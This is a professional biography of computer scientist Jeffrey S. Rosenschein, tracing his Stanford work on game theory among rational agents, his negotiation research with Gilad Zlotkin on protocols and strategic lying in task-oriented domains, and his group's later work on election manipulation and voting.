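# Jeffrey S. Rosenschein: A Professional Biography

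## Education and doctoral research, 1979 to 1986

Jeffrey S. Rosenschein is the Samuel and Will Strauss Professor of Computer Science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and director of its Multiagent Systems Research Group. His field is the study of agents, which are programs or robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals, and of how they interact. He helped bring game theory and mechanism design, two branches of economic theory, into the field. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mechanism design is the design of rules under which self-interested participants produce a result the designer wants. Rosenschein's work with game theory dates from his time as a doctoral student, and he turned to mechanism design in his later work on negotiation, which led to *Rules of Encounter* (1994), his book with Gilad Zlotkin.

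Rosenschein received his first degree, in applied mathematics, from Harvard in 1979, followed by a master's (1982) and a PhD (1986) in computer science from Stanford. These dates come from his biography for a conference talk, *Multiagent Systems, and the Search for Appropriate Foundations* (Rosenschein, 2025). Stanford University's *Intelligent Agents Project* (1985), the final report on the research contract behind much of his doctoral work, dates the dissertation to October 1985. He probably finished that autumn and received the degree the following year.

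### Genesereth's group at Stanford

Rosenschein did his doctoral work in the Heuristic Programming Project, an artificial intelligence laboratory in Stanford's computer science department. He worked there with Michael Genesereth, who had come to Stanford after earning his PhD at Harvard in 1978 and who worked on computational logic. Genesereth was almost certainly his formal adviser. He directs the Stanford Logic Group, whose list of doctoral graduates and their theses includes Rosenschein under 1985. The list does not identify advisers, but Genesereth also co-wrote all four of the reports on interacting agents that Rosenschein produced in 1984. Others on the list from the same years include Russell Greiner, David Smith and Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The group lists Matthew Ginsberg among its past postdoctoral researchers.

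The Office of Naval Research funded the Intelligent Agents Project, which had the modest practical aim of building an intelligent interface to a computer operating system. Part of the group worked on how a single agent could plan before it had information about the state of the machine, move files between remote sites, recover from common errors and decide what to tell the user. Rosenschein contributed to this work too. In a 1983 report with Vineet Singh, he studied how much effort a program should spend looking for the best way to solve a problem before simply trying to solve it. Stanford University recorded that the work found a number of break-even points between looking for the best method and attempting the problem directly.

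The other part of the project concerned multiple agents and brought the group into the young field of distributed artificial intelligence (DAI), which studied how several AI programs can solve problems together. DAI researchers mostly assumed that the programs would cooperate. For example, Konolige and Nilsson, in *Multiple-Agent Planning Systems* (1980), analysed agents that plan around the plans of "other, similar, cooperative agents". Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill ran experiments on which data distributed processors should share, also assuming a common goal. Michael Georgeff allowed agents to have separate goals, but not directly opposed ones, and mainly sought to keep them from interfering with each other over a shared resource.

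Rosenschein and Genesereth later named this habit the benevolent agent assumption. A benevolent agent freely shares data and takes on tasks when asked, because all the agents have a common interest. A self-interested agent pursues only its own goals or those of its owner. The difference matters when the programs belong to different people. For example, when two people's automated secretaries arrange a meeting, each should represent its own employer's wishes.

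### From giving orders to guessing

Before he turned to self-interested agents, Rosenschein studied how one agent could plan for several others. *Synchronization of Multi-Agent Plans* (1982), his first paper in the field, dealt with getting those agents to act in the right order. If one agent is to copy a file and another is to print the copy, the printing may start first unless the plan specifies the sequence. Rosenschein gave the planner a way to represent what the other agents believe, want and can do, a set of communication operations, an explicit means of inducing an agent to act, and operators that delay one action until another has happened. Stanford University described the arrangement as a master/slave relation, but the communication operations let an agent accept some goals and facts but not others, so the planner already had to secure the agents' obedience.

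"Communication and Cooperation", a report he and Genesereth issued in March 1984, dropped the master. The agents now had identical goals but incomplete or conflicting information about the world, and the problem was what they should tell each other. Such agents are still benevolent, and they can interfere with each other only because one of them lacks a fact or has it wrong, which the right message would fix.

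Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein introduced conflicting goals in two further reports that autumn, "Cooperation without Communication" in September and "Solving the Prisoner's Dilemma" in November. They used game theory's simplest device, the payoff matrix, which is a table with a row for each move open to one agent and a column for each move open to the other. Each cell shows what the two receive if they make that pair of moves. The three assumed that the agents could not communicate, and considered what a rational agent could still work out alone.

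Less than one might hope. Take two agents that each choose A or B and always receive the same payoff as each other:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 7 | 4 |
| Row plays B | 5 | 6 |

Both players should clearly play A, but Row cannot prove this by going through the cases, because A is better for Row only if Column also plays A (7 rather than 5), while B is better if Column plays B (6 rather than 4). The three researchers wanted to prove a general theorem that rational agents never end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, but they could not because the agents had no way to communicate.

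They added assumptions. Under "informed rationality", each agent assumes that the other will respond rationally to whatever move it makes. Row then reasons that the other agent will answer A with A, giving Row a payoff of 7, and B with B, giving it 6, so Row picks A. This works, but it is an odd assumption to make about an agent that cannot see Row's move before making its own. The published version, *Cooperation Without Communication* (Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein, 1986), went further and applied rationality to decision procedures as well as single actions, so that an agent can consider which rule for choosing would serve it best. The appeal is clear in a symmetric game, where two agents that follow the same rule will make the same move, and each can compare only the outcomes in which their moves match.

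No such assumption resolved the case in which two outcomes are equally good for both agents and each requires the agents to make different moves. Neither agent can work out by reasoning alone which outcome the other is aiming at. They must communicate to break the tie, even if they only exchange names under a rule that the agent with the lowest name takes the first job.

### *Deals Among Rational Agents*

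Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) next let the agents communicate and make promises. They presented this work, *Deals Among Rational Agents*, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Los Angeles, eight months after it came out as a Stanford report. In their examples, autonomous land vehicles from two allied armies might meet while following different orders, and even enemy vehicles might both gain by avoiding a fight for the moment. Robots building a space station share one goal but will still clash over details when fuel runs low.

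In this procedure, each agent chooses a fallback move and, at the same time, names an offer group, the set of joint outcomes it would accept. Any outcome that appears in every agent's offer group is a deal. If there are several deals, a fair arbiter picks one, and all the agents must carry out their part of it. If there is none, each agent makes its fallback move.

An offer group has to be consistent, meaning that an agent that accepts a given payoff must also accept any outcome that gives it as much or more. Each agent therefore in effect sets a minimum payoff, and Rosenschein and Genesereth proved some results about where a rational agent can set it. An agent can always safely include the outcome it likes best, since the others will either match the offer or leave it without effect. It can leave out outcomes that give it no more than it could get without a deal. Among rational agents, it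 also need not offer an outcome if some other outcome is better for everybody, which Rosenschein and Genesereth had been unable to prove for agents that could not communicate. The last two results depend on assumptions about how the others make their offers.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what this buys. Each agent can cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the usual payoffs, Row's given first, the matrix is:

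| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without deals, Row does better by defecting whatever Column does. Row receives 5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column, so both defect and receive 1, although each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

When the agents can make offers, Row includes the outcome that gives it 5. It leaves out the one that gives it 0, because defecting without a deal always brings at least 1, and it leaves out mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both. Row then has to decide whether to offer mutual cooperation too, which would give it 3. Column will never offer the outcome that gives Row 5, because Column would get 0. If Row held out for that outcome, there would be no deal and Row would get 1, so it loses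 nothing by adding mutual cooperation to its offer group. Column reasons the same way. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only outcome in both offer groups, and each agent receives 3.

Rosenschein and Genesereth concluded that once the agents can communicate "there is no dilemma", but communication removes the dilemma only because their deals are binding. If Row and Column could break a deal to cooperate, each could still raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The model includes binding deals but no explanation of what makes them binding. This assumption is more plausible for software than for prisoners, since a programmer can build an agent that is unable to go back on its word, though someone must still want to build it that way.

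Other games were harder to resolve. In the game of chicken, agents that set a high floor get 3 each, while agents that set a lower one face a draw among payoffs of 2, 3 and 5. The draw is plainly better only if the arbiter is assumed to pick at random, which makes it worth 3.33 on average. Even then, an agent that expects the other to be easygoing can gain by offering only the outcome that gives it 5, and if both do this there is no deal. For a related game, the battle of the sexes, the paper proposes package offers that the other side must match exactly. Each package contains both outcomes, and the arbiter draws between them, which is worth 1.5 to each agent. This solution also assumes that the two agents are equally tough bargainers, which requires comparing one agent's payoffs with another's. The paper acknowledges that utility theory does not ordinarily allow such comparisons.

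### The dissertation

Rosenschein's dissertation, *Rational Interaction*, subtitled "Cooperation Among Intelligent Agents", brought this work together in a single framework for agents whose goals may conflict, with room for limits on communication and for binding promises. At its centre is a hierarchy of assumptions that an agent can make about the rationality of the others, and an analysis of what follows from each. The same hierarchy runs through the papers, where its main levels are these:

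| Level | What the agent assumes about the others | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | They may move at random, or even with malice | Reject a move whose best payoff is below another move's worst |
| Unique | Their moves do not depend on its own | Reject a move that does worse than another against each move they could make |
| Individual | Their moves do not depend on its own, and they are rational | Work out what they will reject, then choose its best reply |
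| Informed | They respond rationally to whatever it does | Settle on a shared best plan without communication |

Suppose an agent's move A yields 1 or 0, depending on the other agent's move, and its move B yields 3 or 2. The agent can choose B without assuming anything about the other agent, because B's worst result is better than A's best. Suppose instead that A yields 4 against one of the other agent's moves and 2 against the other, while B yields 3 and 0 against the same moves. A is better against each move, but B's best result is better than A's worst, so A is the safe choice only if the agent can assume that the other's move does not depend on its own. If the other agent can count on this reasoning, it can predict A and choose its own best reply.

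Offers have a parallel set of levels, and at the lowest an agent could benefit from offering terms that no sensible agent would want. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagined a perverse opponent that grants an agent its best outcome only if the agent has also offered a bad one, and otherwise refuses every deal. An agent can safely rule out the bad terms only if it assumes that the other's offers are fixed in advance.

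Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore criticised the game theory they borrowed, arguing that game theorists had often taken good behaviour for granted. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, for example, assumed in their catalogue of two-by-two games that players will find the one outcome that is best for both, and attributed this to common sense. A program has no common sense, so its designer needs to know exactly which assumption justifies which move. The hierarchy was an attempt to write that down. It does not explain how an agent can find out which level fits another agent it does not know.

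### Who was first

On a Hebrew University page about his early research, Rosenschein stated that he and his colleagues "carried out the first research in artificial intelligence" to analyse multiagent interactions with game theory, and that *Deals Among Rational Agents* was the first article to use these ideas. He also said that the term "benevolent agents" originated in that article. The article supports his claim about the term, because he and Genesereth introduced it there as their own.

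Rosenschein's claim about game theory is correct for the group's published articles, since *Deals* appeared at a conference in August 1985, a year before *Cooperation Without Communication*. But *Deals* was not the group's first work of this kind. Both of the autumn 1984 reports came before its Stanford version, which dates from December. *Deals* adopted and extended the notation of one of them, "Solving the Prisoner's Dilemma", and two of its three methods for ruling out offers rest directly on lemmas from that report. As an account of who had the idea, the claim leaves out Ginsberg, who is not an author of *Deals* but whom Rosenschein and Genesereth thanked for "an invaluable role in the development of our ideas". Rosenschein has not hidden the earlier reports; both are in Hebrew University's *Papers of Jeff Rosenschein and his students*.

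It is harder to tell how the three divided the work. The joint reports list their names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who led. *Deals* lists Rosenschein before Genesereth, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that Rosenschein, then a student, led the work on offers and binding promises. It is fair to credit all three with bringing the payoff matrix to DAI, and Rosenschein and Genesereth with the deal-making model.

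Whether the Stanford group was ahead of researchers elsewhere depends on how the topic is defined. Chess programs had used minimax, an idea from game theory, since the 1950s, but only for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deals* cites a 1984 book by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had run tournaments between computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma, but he was studying how cooperation arises, not designing intelligent agents. Thomas Malone and colleagues had drawn on economics to build a market-like scheduler for networks of computers in 1983. None of this work analyzed how AI agents with partly conflicting goals should reason about each other. In a 1985 report to its sponsor, the Stanford group wrote that such questions "had gone nearly untreated in the AI literature" before the project. This is the group's own assessment, but the earlier work that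 Rosenschein and Genesereth surveyed gives no reason to reject it. Two collections reprinted *Deals* in 1988, and it shared an Influential Paper Award in 2007.

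## The Hebrew University and research on negotiation, to 1998

After his doctoral work at Stanford, Rosenschein joined the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Neither his 2025 biography nor his university home page gives the date or his first post. He was there by August 1989, when a conference paper listed his address as the university's computer science department. He had probably arrived at least a year earlier, since that paper relies on proofs that his doctoral student Gilad Zlotkin wrote up in 1988. By 1994 he was a senior lecturer, a middle rank in the Israeli system.

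Rosenschein did his best-known work with Zlotkin. Between 1989 and 1993 they published conference papers on agents that can share tasks, agents with conflicting goals, deception, and how the right rules for a negotiation depend on its setting. *Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994), published by MIT Press, collected much of this work, and three long journal articles followed in 1996. Rosenschein is listed first on the book, but Zlotkin is listed first on the papers, out of alphabetical order. That order and the 1988 proofs suggest that Zlotkin did a large share of the technical work.

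### Agreeing on the rules in advance

In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein had studied how an agent should make offers under a fixed procedure. He and Zlotkin now studied how to choose the procedure. They imagined a meeting of engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony. Each company builds electronic diaries for its own customers, and the diaries will have to arrange meetings with each other. No company controls how another's programs behave, but they can all agree in advance on a protocol, the rules for which deals the programs may propose and in what order. Each company then gives its own program a strategy to use within those rules. In chess, the protocol would be the rules for moving the pieces, and the strategy would be a player's way of choosing the next move.

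One engineer may care most about quick agreements, another about protection from manipulation. Rosenschein and Zlotkin left the choice of priorities to the engineers and tried to prove which properties each protocol has. An efficient protocol leads to deals that can't be made better for one agent without making another worse off. Under a stable protocol, no designer has a reason to depart from the recommended strategy. They also wanted protocols that need little computation, treat all agents alike and work without a central decision-maker.

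Their simplest illustration was a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers before each call. Suppose three carriers could accept 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, the 18-cent carrier will try to guess how high it can go. It may bid 21 cents and lose a call it could have carried most cheaply. If the lowest bidder instead receives the second-lowest bid, a carrier's bid determines whether it wins but not what it is paid, so the 18-cent carrier can do no better than bid 18 cents. The customer pays 20 cents, slightly more than the lowest bid, and the carriers have no reason to spend money on outguessing each other. The economist William Vickrey had devised this kind of auction decades earlier.

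### Three kinds of domain

A protocol that works in one environment may fail in another, so Rosenschein and Zlotkin sorted environments, or domains, into three classes, each more general than the one before.

In a task-oriented domain, each agent starts with a list of tasks that it could do alone, without helping or hindering the others. The agents negotiate only over who does what. Formally, the domain consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a function that gives the cost of any set of tasks. In the standard example, two postmen each collect a bag of letters, deliver them around a city and return to the post office. The only cost is the distance they walk.

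In a state-oriented domain, an agent wants to bring about any one of a set of acceptable states of the world, and its actions can have side effects. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave the example of a couple with one car. On a weekday both want to drive to work, and whoever takes the car prevents the other from doing so. At the weekend the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and his wife unintentionally clears it for him when she drives to a baseball game. Some goals in these domains are incompatible, but even then the agents may gain by cooperating up to a point.

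In a worth-oriented domain, an agent rates every state on a scale and can settle for achieving part of its goal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin used robots that push tiles into holes of different value. A robot aims to fill all its holes, but it can consider a deal that fills only some.

### How the agents reach a deal

In a task-oriented domain with two agents, a deal is a division of all their tasks between them. The utility of a deal to an agent is the cost of its original tasks minus the cost of its tasks under the deal. For example, a postman who would have walked five miles and now walks three has a utility of 2. If the agents cannot agree, each does its original tasks. This outcome, called the conflict deal, has a utility of 0 for both.

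The negotiation set contains the deals worth discussing. A deal belongs to it if neither agent does worse than under the conflict deal and no other deal is better for one agent without being worse for the other.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) proposed what is now called the monotonic concession protocol for picking one deal from this set, in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. An agent may repeat its last proposal or concede by proposing a deal that is worse for itself and better for the other, but it may never take a concession back. The agents reach an agreement when one proposes a deal that is at least as good for the other as the other's own proposal. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends with the conflict deal. In the 1985 model, the agents could make offers only once.

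The protocol leaves open which agent should concede. For this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein borrowed a strategy from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent opens with the deal in the negotiation set that is best for itself. After each round it works out both agents' risk:

Risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of own offer

An agent's risk is what it would lose by accepting the other's offer, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. An agent with a high risk has relatively little to lose from a breakdown, so it can hold out. The agent with the lower risk therefore concedes, by just enough to make the other agent concede next. If the risks are equal, both concede.

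Suppose that A opens with a deal worth 6 to itself and 1 to B, while B proposes one worth 2 to A and 5 to itself. A then concedes by offering a deal worth 4 to each:

| Round | A's offer (to A, to B) | B's offer (to A, to B) | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 1 | 2, 5 | (6 − 2) / 6 = 0.67 | (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.80 | A |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.50 | (5 − 4) / 5 = 0.20 | B |

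If there are no other deals in the negotiation set, B now proposes 4 and 4 as well, and they agree.

The talks end there because the agent whose offer has the smaller product of the two utilities has the lower risk, and so concedes. A's opening offer has a product of 6 and B's has a product of 10, so A concedes. A's second offer has a product of 16, so B concedes. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that two agents who both use Zeuthen's strategy reach the deal with the highest product, which is also the solution in John Nash's theory of bargaining.

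The strategy is efficient, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that it is not stable. Suppose each postman has one letter and both letters are for the same house. Each asks the other to take both. Their risks are equal, so both concede, and they toss a coin. A designer who knows that the other postman will concede can build one that refuses and never has to make the trip. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's first remedy was to have the agents decide at random whether to concede in the last round, with probabilities that neither could gain by changing. This makes the strategy stable, but sometimes both agents refuse and lose the deal. In the two-letter example they save nothing, because a postman who concedes alone walks as far as he would without a deal and so has no reason to concede.

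Mixed deals, which use a lottery, worked better. The agents carry out one division of the tasks with probability p and the reverse division with probability 1 − p, so they can adjust p by small amounts instead of jumping between a few fixed divisions. With mixed deals, Zeuthen's strategy is stable and gives both agents the same expected utility. The agents also lose no expected utility if they limit themselves to all-or-nothing deals, in which a weighted coin decides which of them does all the work.

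### Lying postmen

So far, each agent has known the other's tasks. If the postmen's bags are closed, they must first tell each other what they have to deliver, and one of them may gain by lying.

In one example, two agents deliver letters along a circular road eight units long that starts and ends at the post office. Agent 1 has one letter for a house one unit along the road and another for a house three units away in the other direction. Agent 2 has a letter for the far side of the circle. Working alone, each would have to walk eight units. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who walks the whole round, and each saves four units on average.

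Now agent 1 hides the letter for the nearest house. It appears to need to walk only six units, so it would not agree to a deal that sends it all the way round. Agent 2 has to go to the far side anyway and can deliver agent 1's other letter on the way, so the only deal left in the negotiation set gives agent 2 both declared letters. Agent 1 then delivers the hidden letter itself, walking two units to the nearest house and back and saving six.

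Agent 1 does not gain from this lie if mixed deals are allowed. Based on its declaration, the agents would agree on a lottery that gives agent 1 a 3/8 chance of having to walk the full circle. Otherwise it still has to make its secret trip of two units. On average it would walk 4.25 units and save 3.75, slightly less than the 4 it would have saved by being honest.

An agent can also invent tasks. Suppose both postmen have letters for the same two houses, one near the post office and one further off in the opposite direction. Each wants the short trip. Agent 1 claims to have another letter for a distant house beyond the near one, so sending it that way seems sensible, and it gets the short trip. If a lottery decides who makes all the deliveries, the apparent extra work counts against agent 1, which ends up with a three-in-four chance of doing everything. Agent 1 might also be asked to hand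 over the nonexistent letter, and a large enough penalty for failing to do so would deter the lie. But a penalty does not help if the agent can produce the letter on demand, for example by scribbling a piece of junk mail. Rosenschein and Zlotkin called such a task a decoy.

Whether a lie can pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993), in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, reported the main results for subadditive and concave domains. With all-or-nothing deals, the full classification is:

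| Domain | How costs combine | Example | Can lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately | Postmen | Hiding a task cannot; inventing a decoy can |
| Concave | An extra task never adds more cost to a larger set of tasks than to a smaller set within it | Agents that share database queries | No |
| Modular | Two sets together cost the sum of their separate costs, minus the cost of the tasks they share | Agents that send faxes and pay for each connection | No |

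Every modular domain is also concave, and every concave domain is also subadditive. Whether lying helps an agent also depends on which deals are allowed. If the agents may use any mixed deal, for example, an agent can benefit from hiding a task even in a modular domain. A standards committee could use these results to identify its domain and choose all-or-nothing deals where they remove the incentive to lie, so that it need not worry about dishonest programs.

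### Limits of the model

The guarantee that honesty is always best covers the postmen, the pair's favourite example, only if the road map has no loops. If the postmen need not return to the post office, the domain is no longer even subadditive. For two houses one unit away in opposite directions, two postmen would then walk one unit each, but a single postman would walk three because he has to double back.

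In the 1989 model, every negotiation is also a separate event, so an agent cannot build a reputation or take revenge. The model assumes that each agent can check whether the other has kept its side of the deal, much as the 1985 model assumed binding promises. Working out how far an agent must travel to deliver a bag of letters means finding the shortest round trip, which is the travelling salesman problem and can take a lot of computation. In their 1996 article on state-oriented domains, Zlotkin and Rosenschein set aside the computation needed to find deals.

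That article also shows how hard it is to keep every desirable property outside the simplest domains. Two drivers at a junction can tell from their lanes where each is going, but not how much the other values getting through. Zlotkin and Rosenschein devised a strict and a tolerant mechanism for agents that declare such values themselves. The strict mechanism was more stable, but the tolerant one was more efficient.

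The concession protocol was designed for two agents. At a 2025 workshop on Rosenschein's work, Ulle Endriss, who studies collective decision-making at the University of Amsterdam, called it arguably the most natural formal model of negotiation between two rational agents, and discussed how to extend it to more. One difficulty is defining a concession. When two agents choose from the negotiation set, any deal that is worse for one is better for the other. With three, an agent can give up something that helps one of the others but hurts the third, and it is unclear whether that should count as a concession.

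Zlotkin and Rosenschein argued in 1996 that game theory fits computers better than people, because a programmer fixes a machine's strategy before play begins. This is less true of agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their designers do not write out a strategy move by move. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, cite the book's three kinds of domain as an early and influential classification, but their own tests use standard bargaining, auction and allocation problems. In one auction, honest bidding was always the best strategy, yet only one of the two models bid its exact value in all 30 trials, and the other did so just once.

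### The Clarke tax and focal points

With another doctoral student, Eithan Ephrati, Rosenschein looked for a way for agents to reach a joint decision without bargaining. In 1991 they proposed using the Clarke tax, a voting method from economics. Each agent states how much each option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total wins. An agent whose statement changes the result pays a tax equal to the loss it causes the others.

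Suppose one agent prefers plan X to plan Y by 5, while two others prefer Y by 2 and by 1. X wins 5 to 3, and the first agent pays 3. If the second agent exaggerated its preference to 6, Y would win 7 to 5, but the agent would owe 4 for a result worth only 2 to it. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. The telephone auction uses the same principle. In both, an agent's statement affects the outcome but does not set the price the agent faces.

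Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) pointed out the method's drawbacks in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*. The agents need something like money to pay the tax, which is wasted because it must leave the system. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's own negotiation protocols avoid that loss.

With Sarit Kraus, Rosenschein returned to a problem from his Stanford years, how agents that cannot communicate can settle on one of two equally good outcomes. The economist Thomas Schelling had observed that people often do this by choosing the option that stands out, such as a famous landmark as a meeting place. He called such an option a focal point. In a paper first presented in 1991, Kraus and Rosenschein studied how automated agents could find focal points. They followed it in 1995 with an experimental study, written with Maier Fenster, whose master's thesis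 on the subject Kraus had supervised. Kraus was a colleague of Rosenschein's who, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*, took her doctorate at the Hebrew University in 1989 under Daniel Lehmann and joined Bar-Ilan University in 1991.

On his Hebrew University page about early research, Rosenschein claimed that he and his co-authors were the first to bring mechanism design and the Clarke tax into AI, and that they introduced focal points to the field. He traced the mechanism design claim to his 1989 paper with Zlotkin. In it, they credited Thomas Malone with earlier using economic theory to give agents a motive for taking on tasks. They went further by asking whether a self-interested designer could gain by changing an agent's strategy or having it lie, which is the central question of mechanism design. In that sense the claim is reasonable, and others support it. The committee that gave the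 book an award in 2026, as quoted by Hebrew University (2026), described it as "introducing game theory and mechanism design to interactions among self-interested agents". ACM SIGAI's *Jeff Rosenschein (2013 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024) calls his work on game theory "pioneering" and lists mechanism design among his contributions.

The claims about the Clarke tax and focal points are plausible but are based on Rosenschein's own account. Both ideas came from economics, and Ephrati and Kraus share the credit with him for bringing them into AI.

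### Two companies

Rosenschein also founded a software company, Kivun, with his brother Robert in about 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli Firm's Software Program Makes Computing Global* (1994). While helping Microsoft produce a Hebrew version of Windows, the brothers found a way to handle many languages in one program. This led to Accent, a word processor that could mix 32 languages and five alphabets in the same document. It went on sale in Europe in January 1994 for about $400. Robert was the company's president. Tech Monitor gave the name of Accent's maker as Accent Software International. Rosenschein's 2025 biography lists him as a co-founder of Accent Software, which went public on the NASDAQ in 1995.

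He also co-founded AgentSoft, where Zlotkin was working by October 1996. Genesys Telecommunications bought it in 1998.

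## Doctoral students and research on voting, coalitions and deception, 1999 to 2024

In the years after *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein's group worked on many subjects. His publication list in dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes papers from 1999 to 2004 on web search, electronic marketplaces, reputation systems and planning, and two from 2004 that continued the work on state-oriented domains. The group's focus changed in 2005, when he and Ariel Procaccia, who had finished his first degree the year before, presented four papers at one European workshop. One was about manipulating elections and two were about coalitions, which are groups of agents that act together and share what they gain. Voting and coalitions became the group's main subjects for the next decade.

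Rosenschein had worked on voting before, when he and Eithan Ephrati proposed using the Clarke tax. The newer work belonged to computational social choice, the study of voting and other collective decisions with the tools of computer science. It concerned how hard it is to find a winner, to benefit from a false vote or to divide a coalition's gains. In 2025 Rosenschein described his work as "among the initiators" of this field. That is fair if the field began in 2006, when it acquired a name and a regular workshop, but John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick had studied the difficulty of manipulating elections in 1989, and Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had extended the question to groups of voters by 2002.

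In 2006 Rosenschein and Procaccia also introduced a measure they called distortion. A ranking does not show how strongly a voter feels, so the winner of an election can be worth less to the voters overall than a losing candidate. Suppose two voters value candidate A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. A wins by two votes to one, although B is worth 1.8 in total and A only 1.2. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total value to the winner's.

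### Thirteen doctoral students

In his 2025 talk, Rosenschein thanked thirteen former and current PhD students: Nitay Alon, Yoram Bachrach, Eithan Ephrati, Claudia Goldman, Omer Lev, Yoad Lewenberg, Reshef Meir, Ariel Procaccia, Zinovi Rabinovich, Gilad Zlotkin, Aviv Zohar, Inon Zuckerman and Michael Zuckerman.

Procaccia is the most decorated of them. His 2009 doctoral dissertation won the Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award. He won the Computers and Thought Award, a leading prize for young AI researchers, in 2015 and the Social Choice and Welfare Prize in 2020, and became an ACM Fellow in 2025. He taught at Carnegie Mellon and moved in 2020 to Harvard, where he has been the Alfred and Rebecca Lin Professor of Computer Science since 2025. He is also a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

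Zohar is at the Hebrew University and Meir is at the Technion in Haifa. *IEEE Intelligent Systems* put Procaccia and Zohar on its 2013 list of "AI's 10 to Watch" and Meir on the next list, in 2016, according to Rosenschein's Hebrew University page. Bachrach worked first at Microsoft Research in Cambridge and later at DeepMind and Meta. He, Zohar and Lewenberg worked with Rosenschein again on a 2015 paper that treated Bitcoin mining pools as coalitions.

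Four others had university posts by 2025: Goldman at the Hebrew University, Rabinovich at Carleton, Inon Zuckerman at Ariel and Lev at Ben-Gurion. Lewenberg was at Google, and Zlotkin and Ephrati were also in business. Alon was about to graduate when AIhub interviewed him in March 2026 for *AI and Theory of Mind*.

### Are elections hard to manipulate?

A voter manipulates an election by submitting a false ranking to get a better result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners can be manipulated, unless one voter always decides the winner. Computer scientists hoped that elections would still be protected if a useful false ranking took too long to find. They showed that finding one is NP-hard under several rules, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with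 the size of the problem.

A problem can be NP-hard even if only a few cases are hard to solve. In *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) asked whether manipulators would usually succeed. They considered a group of voters with different weights who know how everyone else has voted and want a candidate, p, to win. The election uses a scoring rule, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. With three candidates, the Borda rule gives 2, 1 and 0 points, and the veto rule gives 1, 1 and 0. Deciding whether the group can make p win is NP-hard under both rules.

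Suppose an election uses the veto rule and ties go against p. Rivals a and b each lead p by 5 points, and five manipulators have weights of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Each manipulator will rank p first and one rival last, which cuts that rival's lead by the manipulator's weight. To win, p needs at least 6 points of vetoes against each rival. The manipulators have only 12 points in total, so the two heavier ones must veto one rival and the three lighter ones the other. With many manipulators, finding such an exact split can take a very long time.

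Procaccia and Rosenschein used a simple algorithm called Greedy. The manipulators vote one after another, each putting p first and the strongest remaining rival last, without searching for an exact split. If the heaviest voters go first in this example, one rival receives 7 points of vetoes and the other 5, so p loses. With one more manipulator of weight 2, each rival would receive 7 and p would win. Greedy therefore fails mainly when the group has barely enough weight to win.

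To show that such cases are rare, Procaccia and Rosenschein had to decide how likely each election is. An algorithm could look good simply because the chosen distribution contains few difficult elections. They therefore defined a junta distribution, which is meant to concentrate on hard cases, so that an algorithm that usually succeeds there should also succeed under most other reasonable distributions. The name comes from the idea that a few powerful cases represent all the rest. The definition has five conditions:

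| Condition | What it requires | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness | The problem is still NP-hard when limited to cases that can occur | Keeps hard cases in |
| Balance | The chances of "yes" and "no" answers both stay above a fixed level | Stops an algorithm from succeeding by always giving the same answer |
| Dichotomy | Each case has either zero probability or at least a certain minimum | Helps to stop hard cases from having negligible weight |
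| Symmetry | The distribution treats all of p's rivals alike | Prevents a special role for one rival from hiding hard cases |
| Refinement | p loses if all the manipulators vote identically | Removes some easy cases |

Their main theorem covers scoring rules that give no points for last place and some for every other place, including Borda and veto. For any fixed number of candidates, they constructed a junta distribution under which Greedy runs in polynomial time and its chance of error shrinks at least as fast as one over a polynomial in the problem's size. They also proved that Greedy usually succeeds under the uniform distribution.

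Procaccia and Rosenschein expected their definition to be controversial, and the first objections came in March 2007, a month after the article. In the revised version, *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008), Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues pointed out that the result isn't about average-case complexity in the usual sense, because it measures how often an algorithm is right, not its average running time. The definition was intended to make success on a junta distribution carry over to other distributions, but they noted that nobody had proved that it does.

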